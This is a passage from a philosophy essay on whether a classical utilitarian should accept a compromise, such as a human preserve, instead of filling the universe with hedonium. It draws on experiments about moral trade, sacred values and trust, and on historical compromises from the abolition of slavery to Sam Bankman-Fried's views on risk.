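He contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which aims for a chosen ideal society, and with solving the most urgent problems one at a time. Utopias have usually looked appalling to later generations. Solving problems one at a time gives little guidance when many huge problems arrive together, and may lead people to take quick gains that make the long run worse. A viatopia would have things useful for almost any goal, such as material abundance, the ability to trade and a very low risk of catastrophe. It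 would also keep many futures possible, and help people reflect on their values and be persuaded by better arguments over time.

The all-hedonium future fails this test because it can't be undone. A preserve does better, since the people inside it can go on thinking, but a division made today would still commit almost all the galaxies to one theory. Someone who took viatopia seriously would probably keep humanity safe and put off any decision about distant galaxies. On the figures from "Astronomical Waste", a century's delay would lose only a tiny share of the future's value, even by a utilitarian's count.

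MacAskill wants a viatopia to keep options open but also to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it. These aims are in some tension, because rules that protect open debate for centuries will themselves close off some futures. People could also use their options badly. If a future society reflected carefully and then banned hedonium everywhere, a utilitarian would have lost nearly everything by waiting.

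### A utilitarian without doubts

Most of these arguments give no reason to compromise to someone who is completely certain of classical utilitarianism. Their credence in it is 1, so all hedonium has the higher expected choiceworthiness, by 100 to 99. Every delegate in their moral parliament is a utilitarian. They have reason to follow humanity's considered wishes only if doing so is likely to lead to more pleasure than the alternatives.

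Such a person may still be unsure what the theory requires, but that doesn't give them a reason to divide the universe. Suppose they think there is a 60% chance that only digital minds can feel pleasure and a 40% chance that only living tissue can. If a universe full of the right kind of hedonium scores 100 and one full of the wrong kind scores 0, an all-digital universe has an expected value of 60, an all-biological one 40, and an even split 50. When value is linear, hedging only lowers the expected total. Finding out first would be far better, which is a reason to keep people around while the research lasts but not to leave them a galaxy permanently.

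Very few people can justifiably be that certain about a theory that philosophers have disputed since Bentham. But some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman, deny that moral uncertainty affects what a person ought to do. On their view, if utilitarianism is true, someone who chose the divided future when they could safely have filled the universe with hedonium acted wrongly, however reasonable their doubts were.

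Even if they are mistaken, the rules for acting under moral uncertainty are not part of classical utilitarianism. Someone who is 80% confident in the theory can reasonably choose the divided future, but their reason for sparing the Milky Way comes from the 20% chance they give to other moral views.

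## Experiments and surveys on moral bargains, trust and pleasure

Even a utilitarian with no moral doubts may want a compromise, because other people could block anything more ambitious. But offering them a preserve achieves nothing if they refuse all bargains over their deepest values, or don't trust a utilitarian to keep one. And a utilitarian needs to bargain only if people would resist a future devoted to pleasure. Psychologists and political scientists have tested small-scale versions of all three possibilities.

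### Redirecting opposed donations

In Ord's example, two donors on opposite sides of gun control give their money to Oxfam instead of cancelling each other out. The example is easy to turn into an experiment, and in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* Pelc presented similar deals to two samples of Americans in 2024.

In the first experiment, 2,244 people imagined having $100 to give to a political cause and meeting someone called Taylor, who planned to give $100 to the opposing cause. A friend suggested that they each give their money instead to a charity they both liked. Participants had already chosen this charity from a children's hospital, an animal shelter and a conservation group. Half the sample considered donations to Democratic and Republican causes, and 86.2% of them accepted the deal. The other half considered donations to pro-choice and pro-life organisations, and 73% accepted.

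In a second experiment, Pelc tried to make the deal less appealing. It ran from 1 to 4 November 2024, in the last days of the presidential campaign, with 2,139 self-identified Democrats and Republicans. The shared cause was the conservation of public parks, which few people feel strongly about. Even so, 83% accepted the deal, including 88% of moderate partisans and 78% of strong ones.

Pelc's model helps explain why strong partisans were less willing, though not quite as Pelc suggests. Suppose each dollar your party receives is worth γ to you, each dollar the other party receives is worth −γ, and each dollar the charity receives is worth α. If you and the other donor both give $100 to your parties, the donations cancel out and you score 0. If you both redirect the money to the charity, you score 200α. Neither score depends on γ, so a deal that both sides keep is just as good for a strong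 partisan as for a moderate one.

The difference comes from the risk of betrayal. If you keep the deal and the other donor secretly breaks it, you score 100α − 100γ. With α at 0.5, that is −50 for a moderate whose γ is 1, and −250 for a strong partisan whose γ is 3. The moderate should therefore accept if the other donor has more than a one-in-three chance of keeping the deal, while the strong partisan should accept only if that chance is above about 71%.

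Pelc also varied whether the other donor was a moderate or a strong partisan. People were about as likely to accept a deal with a moderate (82%) as with a strong partisan (83%). Pelc suggests that people saw more to gain from stopping a committed opponent but also disliked dealing with one, and that the two effects cancelled out. A simpler explanation is that keeping $100 from the other party is worth the same whoever would have given it.

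When Pelc asked people in the first experiment for their main reservation, distrust was the most common specific answer.

| Main reservation | Party donations | Abortion donations |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor might not keep the deal | 27% | 23% |
| My side's organisations are more effective | 12% | 14% |
| People should not make deals on the basis of political or moral beliefs | 14% | 17% |
| I would be betraying my beliefs | 4% | 12% |
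| None of these | 43% | 34% |

Pelc concludes that practical worries matter more than moral ones. That is clear for party donations, where 39% chose one of the two practical worries and 18% chose one of the two moral ones. On abortion, the gap is smaller, at 37% to 29%. A dispute about whether humanity should continue would probably be more like the abortion case, and might provoke many more moral objections.

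The draft's introduction describes consequentialists as significantly more open to moral trade, but the results give this little support. Pelc measured how consequentialist people were by how far they agreed with six statements, such as that it is permissible to sacrifice one person to save many. In the first experiment, those who leaned consequentialist were more willing to trade, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level, weaker than the usual standard. In the second, there was no relationship. Few participants scored as strict consequentialists, so the experiments reveal little about how committed utilitarians would behave.

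A compromise would be more likely to last if making a deal also made opponents friendlier. The abstract of a conference version, *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, suggests that deals may do this by fostering political tolerance, but the effect was not statistically significant in the draft's results.

Large majorities accepted these deals, but nobody had to give up any money. A law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles tried to set up a real exchange, RePledge, for the 2012 presidential election. The Federal Election Commission approved it, but it never ran because it lacked funds.

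The deals also demanded much less than a division of the universe would. Each donor agreed to stop doing something the other opposed, and the money went to a cause that neither minded. To accept the preserve, people would have to let utilitarians use a hundred billion galaxies for a project they might find horrifying. A closer test would offer opponents of abortion a ban in their own town in return for accepting a permanent right to abortion everywhere else.

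### When an offer makes things worse

Pelc's first experiment suggests that how a bargain is presented affects whether people accept it. Before hearing about Taylor, half the participants read a short explanation of how members of Congress trade votes. Pelc expected this to make moral trade seem normal, but it made people less willing to accept the bargain. The effect disappeared among those who leaned consequentialist. Pelc thinks the comparison reminded everyone else of their misgivings about moral compromise.

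The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies such misgivings, uses the term "taboo trade-off" for weighing a sacred value, such as a human life, against an ordinary good, such as money. In an experiment that he and his colleagues published in 2000, people read about a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to spend $1 million on saving a child or on the hospital's other needs. They thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he saved the child. People might also think worse of a utilitarian who announced after careful calculation that humanity was worth sparing.

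Most of the early experiments used American students and invented situations. The students were often outraged by the idea of trading a sacred value for money, but would sometimes trade one sacred value for another. Since they could also change their commitments fairly easily, some researchers concluded that such values were only "pseudosacred", and that people would give them up if offered enough.

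Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested this on people with far more at stake. They surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. All the participants opposed compromise on the issues in question. The researchers classed 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around 80% of the refugees as moral absolutists, who would reject a trade-off however much their people gained.

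Each participant responded to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one experiment with settlers, the versions were:

- Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank, and the result is a Jewish state and a Palestinian state.
- The terms are the same, but the United States also pays Israel $1 billion a year for a hundred years.
- The terms are the same as in the first version, but the Palestinians also give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

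The money reduced anger and support for violent opposition among people who were not absolutists, as an economist would expect, but it increased both among absolutists. The same thing happened when the extra benefit was a life of peace and prosperity instead of money.

Symbolic concessions worked much better. When the other side gave up something sacred, the odds that an absolutist settler would express intense support for violence fell by three-quarters. Among absolutist students, the odds of intense anger and disgust at the deal fell by about half. People did not become more confident that the deal would succeed, so the concessions seem to have mattered for their own sake.

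These findings do not contradict Pelc's. Pelc's participants gave up a donation rather than a homeland, in return for money for a good cause rather than for themselves. Ginges and his colleagues found that absolutists opposed a deal less fiercely when it included a symbolic concession, not that they would accept it. Both studies used hypothetical deals, although the settlers and refugees were considering terms that politicians in the region often discuss.

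A later review, *What Sustains Wars*, also warns that attempts to buy off devoted fighters could well backfire, though it grants that groups competing for power may also calculate costs and benefits. Atran and Axelrod, in *Reframing Sacred Values*, add evidence from interviews with leaders on both sides of the conflict and suggest that reframing sacred values can help overcome barriers to a settlement. Leaders' views matter because leaders, rather than a random sample of the public, would negotiate any real agreement.

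The experiments suggest that a utilitarian should be careful about how they propose the preserve. Shulman and Bostrom's point that even 0.01% of resources would make humans astronomically rich is a good argument for people who are open to a deal, but people who regard humanity's future as sacred might take it as a bribe. A symbolic concession could work better, but a classical utilitarian would find it unusually hard to make one. The concessions in the experiments mattered because they involved something sacred to the side making them, and a classical utilitarian will trade anything for enough pleasure. Perhaps the nearest equivalent is to publicly and permanently renounce any claim to the resources inside the preserve.

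### Trusting someone who would push the stranger

In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone pushes a large stranger off a bridge into its path. In *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) asked whether people would trust someone who favoured pushing him.

They measured trust with a game. The player receives a small sum and may send any part of it to a partner. The experimenter multiplies what the player sends, and the partner then decides how much to return. Before playing, participants learned how their partner had answered the footbridge dilemma. In a version with real money and 144 people, participants sent 59% of their sum to partners who refused to push the stranger and 40% to partners who would push him. When the researchers asked which kind of partner participants would rather have,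 74% chose the one who refused.

The researchers then changed the dilemma to find out what people were reacting to.

| Dilemma | Participants | Sent to a partner who rejected the killing | Sent to a partner who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the stranger off the bridge | 144 | 59% | 40% |
| Drop him through a trapdoor | 101 | 67% | 56% |
| Divert the trolley onto a track with one worker | 122 | 53% | 59% |
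| Kill a trapped soldier who faces death by torture | 145 | 51% | 64% |

The trapdoor result shows that people were reacting to more than physical violence. When the trolley was diverted and the one death was a side effect, the difference was not statistically significant. In the case where a soldier begs his commander not to leave him to the torturers, people sent more to partners who approved of killing him. Everett and his colleagues think people trust those who respect others' wishes and don't use them as mere means.

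By that standard, replacing humanity would do badly. Those who died would not have consented, and their bodies and planet would be used to produce pleasure for others. The preserve would do much better, because it would not interfere with people who want to be left alone.

Another experiment in the series tested whether reluctance helps. People thought less badly of a partner who would push the stranger if that partner had found the decision very difficult rather than very easy. But they did not send the reluctant partner significantly more money. A utilitarian who would replace humanity but deeply regret it might therefore seem nicer without being trusted much more.

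*Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists one replication of the study, from 2017, and classes it as successful. A larger experiment in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023) later challenged the usual interpretation. In its scenario, gas is leaking into a room of patients at a military hospital, and a doctor can save them by venting the gas into a room with one soldier in it. The researchers wrote 32 versions of the story, varying details such as the number of patients and whether the gas was lethal, and analysed the answers of 930 people.

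Those details mattered much less than whether the partner agreed with the participant. On a five-point scale, participants who would vent the gas trusted partners who agreed with them about 1.2 points more than partners who disagreed. Among participants who would not vent it, the difference was about 0.8 points. Most participants favoured venting the gas, so utilitarian partners earned more trust overall.

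In the 2016 experiments, by contrast, participants who would have pushed the stranger mostly showed no preference for partners who agreed with them. Bostyn and colleagues acknowledge that their main study tested only one basic story, although people in their pilot study of the footbridge dilemma also trusted those who agreed with them.

Both explanations predict distrust of anyone who wants to replace humanity, since most people would both disagree with the plan and see it as using others as mere means. But if trust depends mainly on respect for others' wishes, utilitarians can earn it by promising to leave people alone. If it depends mainly on agreement, two sides that need a compromise will distrust each other whatever they promise, because they disagree, and they will need inspections and penalties.

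The experiments measured whether people seemed trustworthy, not whether they were. The sums were also tiny, with a total stake of 30 cents in one version. If people judge others by what they say about dilemmas, a calculating utilitarian can win trust by giving the popular answer.

### Sacrifice and impartiality in leaders

Utilitarianism combines a willingness to harm some people for the sake of others with an equal concern for everyone. People may feel differently about the two, so *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett et al., 2018) examined them separately in four studies with 2,086 participants. During the pandemic, researchers had a chance to do this on a much larger scale.

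*Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (Everett, Colombatto and Crockett, 2021) reports an experiment conducted in November and December 2020 with 23,929 participants in 22 countries. Each participant read about leaders who took sides in disputes about COVID-19. Three of the disputes involved sacrificing some people's interests for the greater good: whether to give younger patients priority for ventilators, whether to consider ending lockdowns despite the deaths that might follow, and whether to make people carry tracing devices. The other two were about whether a country should keep medicine and protective equipment for its own citizens or send them wherever they would do the most good.

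On a seven-point scale, leaders who took the utilitarian side in the first three disputes scored 3.35 for trust, compared with 4.95 for leaders who took the other side. But in the other two disputes, utilitarian leaders scored 4.51, compared with 3.98 for those who put their own citizens first. The pattern held across countries.

Participants also voted for a leader to take charge of a real donation to UNICEF, knowing that the leader could keep some of the money. The utilitarian had about a 21% chance of getting a participant's vote in the disputes about sacrifice and a 50% chance in the disputes about impartiality, so impartial leaders had no advantage when money was involved. The voting results are less reliable than the ratings, because nearly half the participants failed a comprehension check and were excluded from the analysis. The difference between the two kinds of dispute was also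 not significant in one of the two statistical models that the researchers had planned in advance.

This partly supports Shulman's argument that utilitarians have reason to let their theory give way to a less threatening one. The results suggest that people object much more to the sacrifices utilitarians would impose than to utilitarians' concern for strangers. A utilitarian who offers the preserve stops demanding the most threatening sacrifice and can remain impartial. But the strangers in the experiment were living people in other countries. Participants who were happy to send them medicine might not feel similar concern for minds that do not exist yet, especially minds that would exist only to feel pleasure.

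### Choosing the experience machine

In his best-known objection to hedonism, Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you wanted while you floated in a tank, believing they were real. He expected most people to refuse it, and concluded that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside.

When the philosopher Dan Weijers put Nozick's experience machine scenario to students, more than four in five said they would not connect. But some gave reasons that the thought experiment is meant to rule out, such as the risk that the machine would break down. Refusals for such reasons are not evidence that people value reality for its own sake.

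Felipe De Brigard, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, tested another explanation in 2010 by reversing the choice. He asked American students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole life in an experience machine and could now leave. When he told them nothing about their real life, only about half wanted to leave. The result was similar when he told them that they were really a rich artist in Monaco, and most chose to stay when real life meant a prison cell. If reality were what mattered most, nearly everyone should have left. People seem attached to the life they know, whether or not it is real.

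Weijers tried to remove this attachment by asking about a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his best experiences had happened in the machine. Respondents were close to evenly divided on what would be best for him.

These results weaken Nozick's argument but give hedonism little support. Attachment to the status quo may explain many of the original refusals, so a hedonist can fairly call them poor evidence against the theory. But if people believed that only pleasure mattered, nearly all should have chosen the machine for Weijers's stranger, and about half did not. The samples were small and mostly students, and imagining such a choice is very different from facing it.

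It is also unclear whether attachment to one's existing life is a mistake. Psychologists can show that familiarity affects a choice, but not whether it should. Arneson's devotion to his wife and friends is an attachment to the status quo, and he would still have it after learning how pleasant the alternative was.

The source of the attachment matters less for predicting resistance, because people who refuse to give up a familiar life will resist a hedonium project even if their refusal is a bias. The machine experiments probably underestimate this resistance, since someone who connects to the machine survives, whereas in the all-hedonium future they would die and other minds would have the pleasure. The experiments are more relevant to Pearce's uplift, which would let people keep their lives and make them happier.

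### Opinions about future populations

Surveys on population ethics address more directly what the universe should contain. In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Lucius Caviola, David Althaus and colleagues report nine experiments with 5,776 participants. On average, participants thought it good to create a new happy person and bad to create a new unhappy one. Most philosophers who give priority to existing people deny that creating a happy person is good, so ordinary opinion is closer to the total view on this point.

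Participants thought a population needed more happy people than unhappy ones before its existence was good overall, whereas for a classical utilitarian, equal amounts of happiness and suffering cancel out. They cared about average welfare as well as the total. Some thought it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if the newcomers were slightly less miserable than everyone else, because this raised the average. When the researchers encouraged participants to reflect, their preference for the larger total grew stronger.

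That last result gives classical utilitarians only weak evidence that careful thought favours their theory, because a few minutes' reflection during a survey is much shorter than the long reflection Yudkowsky had in mind. People might also endorse a larger total in a simple comparison but reject it once they realised it could mean being replaced.

Stefan Schubert, Caviola and Nadira Faber surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States for *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. A utilitarian who expects a vast and happy future would say that the greatest loss comes from the final 20%, because their deaths also prevent that future. Only about a quarter of the British participants agreed. The proportion rose to about three-quarters when the researchers told participants that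 humanity would otherwise have a very long and extremely good future.

People can therefore give great weight to lives that do not exist yet, at least when someone describes those lives to them. But the future that changed their minds was a human one. A utilitarian who wanted the same support for hedonium would have to persuade them that a future with nobody like them in it matters just as much.

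## Historical compromises and attempts to maximise

Experiments can offer people only small or imaginary bargains, but historical bargains over slavery, land and religion were real, and the people who made them cared a great deal about the result. History also includes a self-described classical utilitarian who controlled billions of dollars and was willing, at least in theory, to risk the world on a bet.

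### Paying slave-owners to end slavery

When Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807, abolitionists did not try to end slavery itself. *1833 Slavery Abolition Act* (Baker, 2024) describes this as a deliberate tactic. The planters had a powerful lobby, and the abolitionists hoped that ending the trade would improve life for the about 700,000 people still enslaved in the British West Indies and gradually lead to their freedom. It didn't, and in 1823 they began campaigning in Parliament for gradual emancipation.

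By 1833 the abolitionists were much stronger. About 60,000 enslaved people in Jamaica had rebelled in the winter of 1831–32, and reports of the authorities' brutal response had led to calls in the Commons for immediate emancipation. More than 200 candidates who had pledged to support it won seats in the 1832 election. Even so, the planters' lobby secured two large concessions in the Slavery Abolition Act of August 1833.

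The Slavery Abolition Act 1833 granted slave-owners £20 million, equal to 40% of government spending that year, and set up a system called apprenticeship. The Act freed children under six at once, but everyone else could be made to work for their former owners for another four to six years. According to King's Collections, apprentices worked without pay for three-quarters of the working week, and could buy their freedom early if they saved enough from their earnings in the remaining quarter.

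The owners gave up their legal claim to other people and received money and labour in return. The abolitionists got an end to slavery, though not as soon as some of them wanted. The people who had been enslaved received no compensation. *Unequal*, a post by Leigh Day, a law firm that has assisted Caribbean governments seeking reparations, cites the historian Hilary Beckles's estimate that apprentices supplied a further £27 million in unpaid labour. By that estimate, their labour made up 57% of what the owners received. The estimate comes from one side of a continuing dispute, but the apprentices' labour was clearly a large part of what owners received for freeing them.

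A classical utilitarian would ask how long freedom would have taken without the deal. Apprenticeship began in August 1834 and ended in August 1838, so an adult who served throughout did the equivalent of three years' unpaid work. If rejecting the deal would have prolonged slavery by more than three years, the deal was better for that person, even before counting slavery's other cruelties. Another alternative was the scheme that Viscount Howick, a minister at the Colonial Office, drafted before he resigned in 1833. Howick had dismissed the owners' demand for compensation, and nobody knows whether Parliament would have passed his scheme.

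Apprenticeship ended two years before the longest terms were due to expire, so the owners kept the money but lost some of the promised labour. The abolitionists had tolerated slavery in 1807, returned to the subject in 1823 and were rid of its last remnant in the West Indies by 1838. They were right to keep going. This history might still worry people inside a human preserve, because a utilitarian who thinks the preserve is a waste of stars could reason in the same way and treat each settlement as a stage on the way to the next.

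### Debt-for-nature swaps

In July 1987 the environmental group Conservation International used a $100,000 donation to buy $650,000 of Bolivia's foreign debt. It agreed to cancel the debt if Bolivia protected 3.7 million acres in the Amazon region. The Los Angeles Times article *Bolivia to Preserve Forest in Swap for Reduced Debt* (1987) reports that Bolivia kept ownership of the land and approved a $250,000 fund to manage it. The lenders got some money for a loan they doubted would be repaid in full.

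Pelc treats this swap as a moral trade between parties who both valued the forest but weighed it differently against their other aims. By the conservationists' standard it looked like a bargain, and others copied it. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2024) counts 145 such swaps since the 1980s. The largest was in 2023, when Ecuador exchanged $1.63 billion of debt for a $656 million loan and committed about $450 million to conservation around the Galápagos Islands.

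Debt-for-nature swaps have relieved very little debt. Between 1987 and 2023, they covered $8.4 billion, while low- and middle-income countries paid more than $7.6 trillion to service their debts. The gains for nature are hard to measure. In *Debt-For-Nature Swaps*, Barinaga (2026) judges success by the money raised, because acres and species are difficult to compare across projects. The economist Jayati Ghosh told Carbon Brief that there is no evidence that swaps have worked for nature. A classical utilitarian would also want to know how the animals in a protected forest feel, since on that theory a forest has no value of its own.

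Local people have often had little say in debt-for-nature swaps. Carbon Brief reports that the Bolivian deal settled the legal status of the land before Indigenous communities could establish their claims to it. Three years later, Indigenous marchers demanded a "complete restructuring" of the forest's management plan. The Christian Science Monitor's *Indians Seek Revision Of Debt-for-Nature Swap* (1990) notes that timber companies controlled 1.4 million acres of the forest. Amazonian leaders made a similar complaint about a swap that Ecuador completed in December 2024, according to Mongabay's *Ecuador's next debt-for-nature deal falls short of Indigenous involvement* (2025). But such exclusion can be avoided, as in the Seychelles, where the government spent several years consulting fishing communities about its 2015 swap.

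Governments can also resent the terms of debt swaps. Mint's *Bankers Pitching EM Debt Swaps Hit a Wall in a Once-Hot Market* reports that some worry that nature targets push aside health and poverty, which local people consider more urgent. A country short of money may accept a conservationist's priorities without coming to share them.

Such deals can still outlast the people who sign them. Gabon had a military coup within weeks of its 2023 swap. Miriri (2026), in *Trio of African countries eyeing debt-for-nature swaps, Nature Conservancy says*, quotes the Nature Conservancy's head of Africa as saying that the new government is honouring the deal, though he is not a neutral source because his organisation is negotiating more swaps. A deal may also fail without anyone breaking it. In Zambia, the money from a 1989 swap ran out within a year because the currency lost so much of its value.

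### Slavery in the US Constitution

The delegates who drafted the US Constitution in 1787 secured the southern states' agreement partly by protecting slavery. The Constitution counted three-fifths of the enslaved population when allocating seats in the House of Representatives, which gave slave states more power. It stopped Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808 and required states to return those who escaped. Ellis, in *On Constitutional Compromise*, calls the deal on slavery a backroom bargain.

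The bargain achieved a great deal by the delegates' standards, because it made the union possible. Enslaved people had no part in the bargain. Their number grew from about 700,000 in the 1790 census to almost four million in the 1860 census.

The philosopher Avishai Margalit uses this case to test his idea of a rotten compromise, which *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace* (Margalit, 2006) defines as an agreement that establishes or maintains a political order based on systematic cruelty and humiliation, where humiliation means treating humans as nonhuman. He thinks people should reject such agreements whatever the benefits, unless accepting one is the only way to prevent much worse cruelty and humiliation. The victims are usually not party to the deal, as in the formal bargaining models, where those without power get nothing unless someone else speaks for them.

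For Margalit, whether the Constitution was a rotten compromise depends on what its framers could have believed in good faith. It was rotten if the soundest judgement at the time was that the union would help to maintain slavery. To avoid that verdict, the framers had to reasonably expect that the union would hasten slavery's end, and that the end would come within a generation. James Madison defended the 1808 clause on the grounds that the previous arrangement allowed slave imports forever. Margalit replies that a 20-year wait pushes the one-generation test to its limit, but he does not give a definite verdict.

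In *Cockroaches and Compromise*, a review of Margalit's later book on the subject, Starr argues that the Constitution fails the test because limiting imports did nothing for people already enslaved. The legal scholar Sanford Levinson also calls its protection of slavery a rotten compromise. The political scientists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson object to the test itself. Starr reports that they find the one-generation limit arbitrary and generally favour any compromise that improves on the status quo, unless it would block a better one later.

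A classical utilitarian is closer to Gutmann and Thompson, and would add up the suffering under each option over any length of time, so the framers' predictions matter. Many of them thought slavery was dying out. They did not foresee the cotton gin, a machine for separating cotton fibre from seed, which soon made slavery far more profitable. A utilitarian who signed in 1787 because they expected slavery to die out would have been badly wrong about the next generation, let alone the next billion years.

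Margalit bases the limit on his view that nobody may sacrifice the lives of one generation for a better future. He calls a generation sacrificed in this way a "desert generation", after the Israelites who died in the wilderness before their children reached the Promised Land. In the all-hedonium future, everyone now alive would be a desert generation. Classical utilitarians can't accept this objection as a principle, because they give a life the same weight whenever it occurs.

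The test also applies to what happens inside a preserve. Margalit has humans in mind, but if his idea of cruelty covers all sentient beings, a compromise that let people in the preserve torment digital minds would be rotten even if every other galaxy were filled with hedonium. A classical utilitarian would still accept it if no better terms were available. *Political Compromise and Dirty Hands*, first published in 2022, distinguishes rotten compromises from "dirty" ones, which people ought to make although they do wrong in making them. Many people would feel that way about accepting such a deal, but on a strict maximiser's view, accepting the best deal available is not wrong.

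### Religious toleration as truce or principle

Slave-owners and lenders accepted money, but Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe disagreed about salvation. Many on both sides believed that rulers had a duty to suppress heresy. These religious settlements are probably the closest historical parallel to dividing the universe between rival ultimate values.

The Peace of Augsburg in 1555 let most princes of the Holy Roman Empire choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their own territories. Subjects who disagreed could leave. Each side gave up the immediate hope of a single true church and gained security where it already ruled. Calvinists were not included until the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, after a war that killed millions. That treaty also protected many religious minorities by guaranteeing the rights of worship they had held in 1624.

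Religious compromises could be fragile, as in France. The Edict of Nantes of 1598 gave French Protestants limited freedom of worship, and Henry IV also let them garrison fortified towns. The crown abolished their military privileges in 1629. Louis XIV revoked the edict in 1685, and perhaps 200,000 Protestants fled.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls called toleration of this kind a *modus vivendi*, or way of living together. Each side keeps the peace only because it cannot win. Rawls wanted toleration to survive shifts in power. He thought people who live under tolerant institutions for long enough can come to value them, and then support them for moral reasons drawn from their own religion or philosophy. He called this an overlapping consensus.

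Rawls suggested that even the classical utilitarianism of Bentham and Sidgwick could join an overlapping consensus on liberal justice. Because people have limited knowledge of how institutions will turn out, and legal rules can be only so complicated, a utilitarian might decide that liberal justice is the best workable approximation to what utility requires. This is a reason to support toleration, but it depends on human limitations. It would have much less force for Hare's archangel, or anyone else who could reliably calculate the results of converting a galaxy.

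In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), the political philosopher John Gray describes two kinds of liberalism. One treats toleration as a route to agreement about the best way to live, while the other looks for terms on which different ways of life can coexist. Gray defends the second, which he calls *modus vivendi*, because he thinks humans can flourish in many ways that reason cannot rank. On his view, people need common institutions but not common values, and each side can have its own reasons for wanting peace. A classical utilitarian can't agree that the ways of life are impossible to rank, but can still have reasons for wanting peace.

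The revocation of the Edict of Nantes supports Rawls's worry about truces. But toleration has since survived in much of Europe, even where one church had an overwhelming majority, so it seems to have become more than a truce. This may be because believers learned to tolerate people they thought were damned, or because they became less sure that anyone was. The first explanation would be an encouraging precedent for a utilitarian who wants to respect the preserve while still believing that hedonium would be better. The second would mean that peace lasted because people's ultimate values changed.

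Margalit draws on Immanuel Kant's view that a treaty is only a truce if a party tacitly reserves some matter for a future war. Margalit's own example is "unredeemed" territory, land that one side still regards as rightfully its own. A utilitarian with a linear view would always regard the Milky Way as unredeemed territory. Margalit also distinguishes bargains that only benefit both sides from fuller compromises, in which each side recognises the other's point of view as legitimate. A maximiser can easily make the first kind, but one who thinks the preservationists' preferences matter only through the pleasure they bring will find it harder to recognise the preservationists' view as legitimate.

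### Double or nothing

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was unusually open about holding the maximising view. In a January 2022 podcast interview, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether he was a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian, and he said yes (Cowen, 2022). Cowen suggested that it is cheaper to replace people, by encouraging more births, than to extend their lives. Bankman-Fried agreed, and said this was why he didn't find research on life extension very compelling.

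Cowen then proposed a version of the 51/49 bet described earlier, in which winning creates a second Earth and losing makes everything disappear. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and keep playing. Bankman-Fried pointed out that nobody could know the odds, and that a second Earth might not double the value if people would have settled that planet anyway. With those caveats, he went along with the hypothetical. When Cowen objected that repeated play would lead to nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied that it might lead instead to "an enormously valuable existence".

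At 2% a round, the expected number of Earths grows slowly, while the chance of having any left falls quickly.

| Rounds | Chance that anything is left | Earths if it is | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1 in 840 | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1 in 700,000 | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

After 20 rounds, the expected value has risen by almost half, but all of it comes from a tiny chance of having about a million Earths. A maximiser has no good place to stop, because playing any fixed number of rounds has a higher expected value than refusing to play, and each extra round raises it further. Yet someone who never stops is certain to lose everything, which is worse than never having played.

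FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried received a 25-year prison sentence for defrauding its customers (Confino, 2024, *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*). He had been the largest single source of funding committed to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the resources it has (Wiblin, 2022, *Sam Bankman-Fried on taking a high-risk approach to crypto and doing good*). The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which published Wiblin's interview, had presented him as a positive example but withdrew its endorsement within a week of the bankruptcy. All the staff of his Future Fund resigned.

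The interview doesn't show that Bankman-Fried was applying his view of the game when he committed fraud, since someone can hold an extreme view about imaginary universes and still commit fraud for ordinary reasons. He also didn't calculate everything. He told Cowen that he had struggled to give up meat until he adopted a flat rule, because deciding meal by meal took too much thought. This is a small example of indirect utilitarianism, and he would have done much better with a flat rule about customers' money too.

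Two months before FTX collapsed, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published an essay warning that maximisation is perilous. He argued that people who maximise one thing tend to sacrifice everything else, which is especially dangerous when they aren't sure what they should be maximising. He thought effective altruists mostly avoided the danger because they were moderate and had a normal mixture of values. Carleton University's *What can the philanthropic sector take from the downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried* describes his concerns as mild. After the collapse, Karnofsky wrote that he would make the reassuring part of the essay less reassuring.

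Utilitarians can reply that the fraud was wrong by their standards too. It harmed customers, ruined projects that depended on the money and damaged the reputation of everyone associated with it. Because this wider damage was foreseeable, they can call the gamble a mistake rather than a good bet that happened to lose. Even a little such damage can make a bet like Cowen's a bad one. Suppose someone stakes a charitable fund on a 51% chance of doubling it and a 49% chance of losing it all. The expected gain is 2% of the stake. If losing would also damage other people's projects by more than about 4% of the stake, the expected gain becomes a loss.

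This is a good reply to anyone who thinks utilitarianism recommends fraud in ordinary life, but it doesn't apply to the pure version of Cowen's game, which has no customers to cheat or bystanders to let down. To refuse that game, a utilitarian has to give up risk neutrality or linear value, or doubt that anyone could know the odds.

### What the cases leave open

For a utilitarian with ordinary powers, these cases support caution. Opponents can make even a widely supported reform expensive, as the planters did in 1833. Forecasts fail, and people who break trust lose allies they still need. It also helps if people can revise a settlement. Campaigners ended apprenticeship early, and later treaties and laws extended toleration to people the early ones had excluded. A utilitarian who converts a galaxy and kills its inhabitants cannot correct the mistake.

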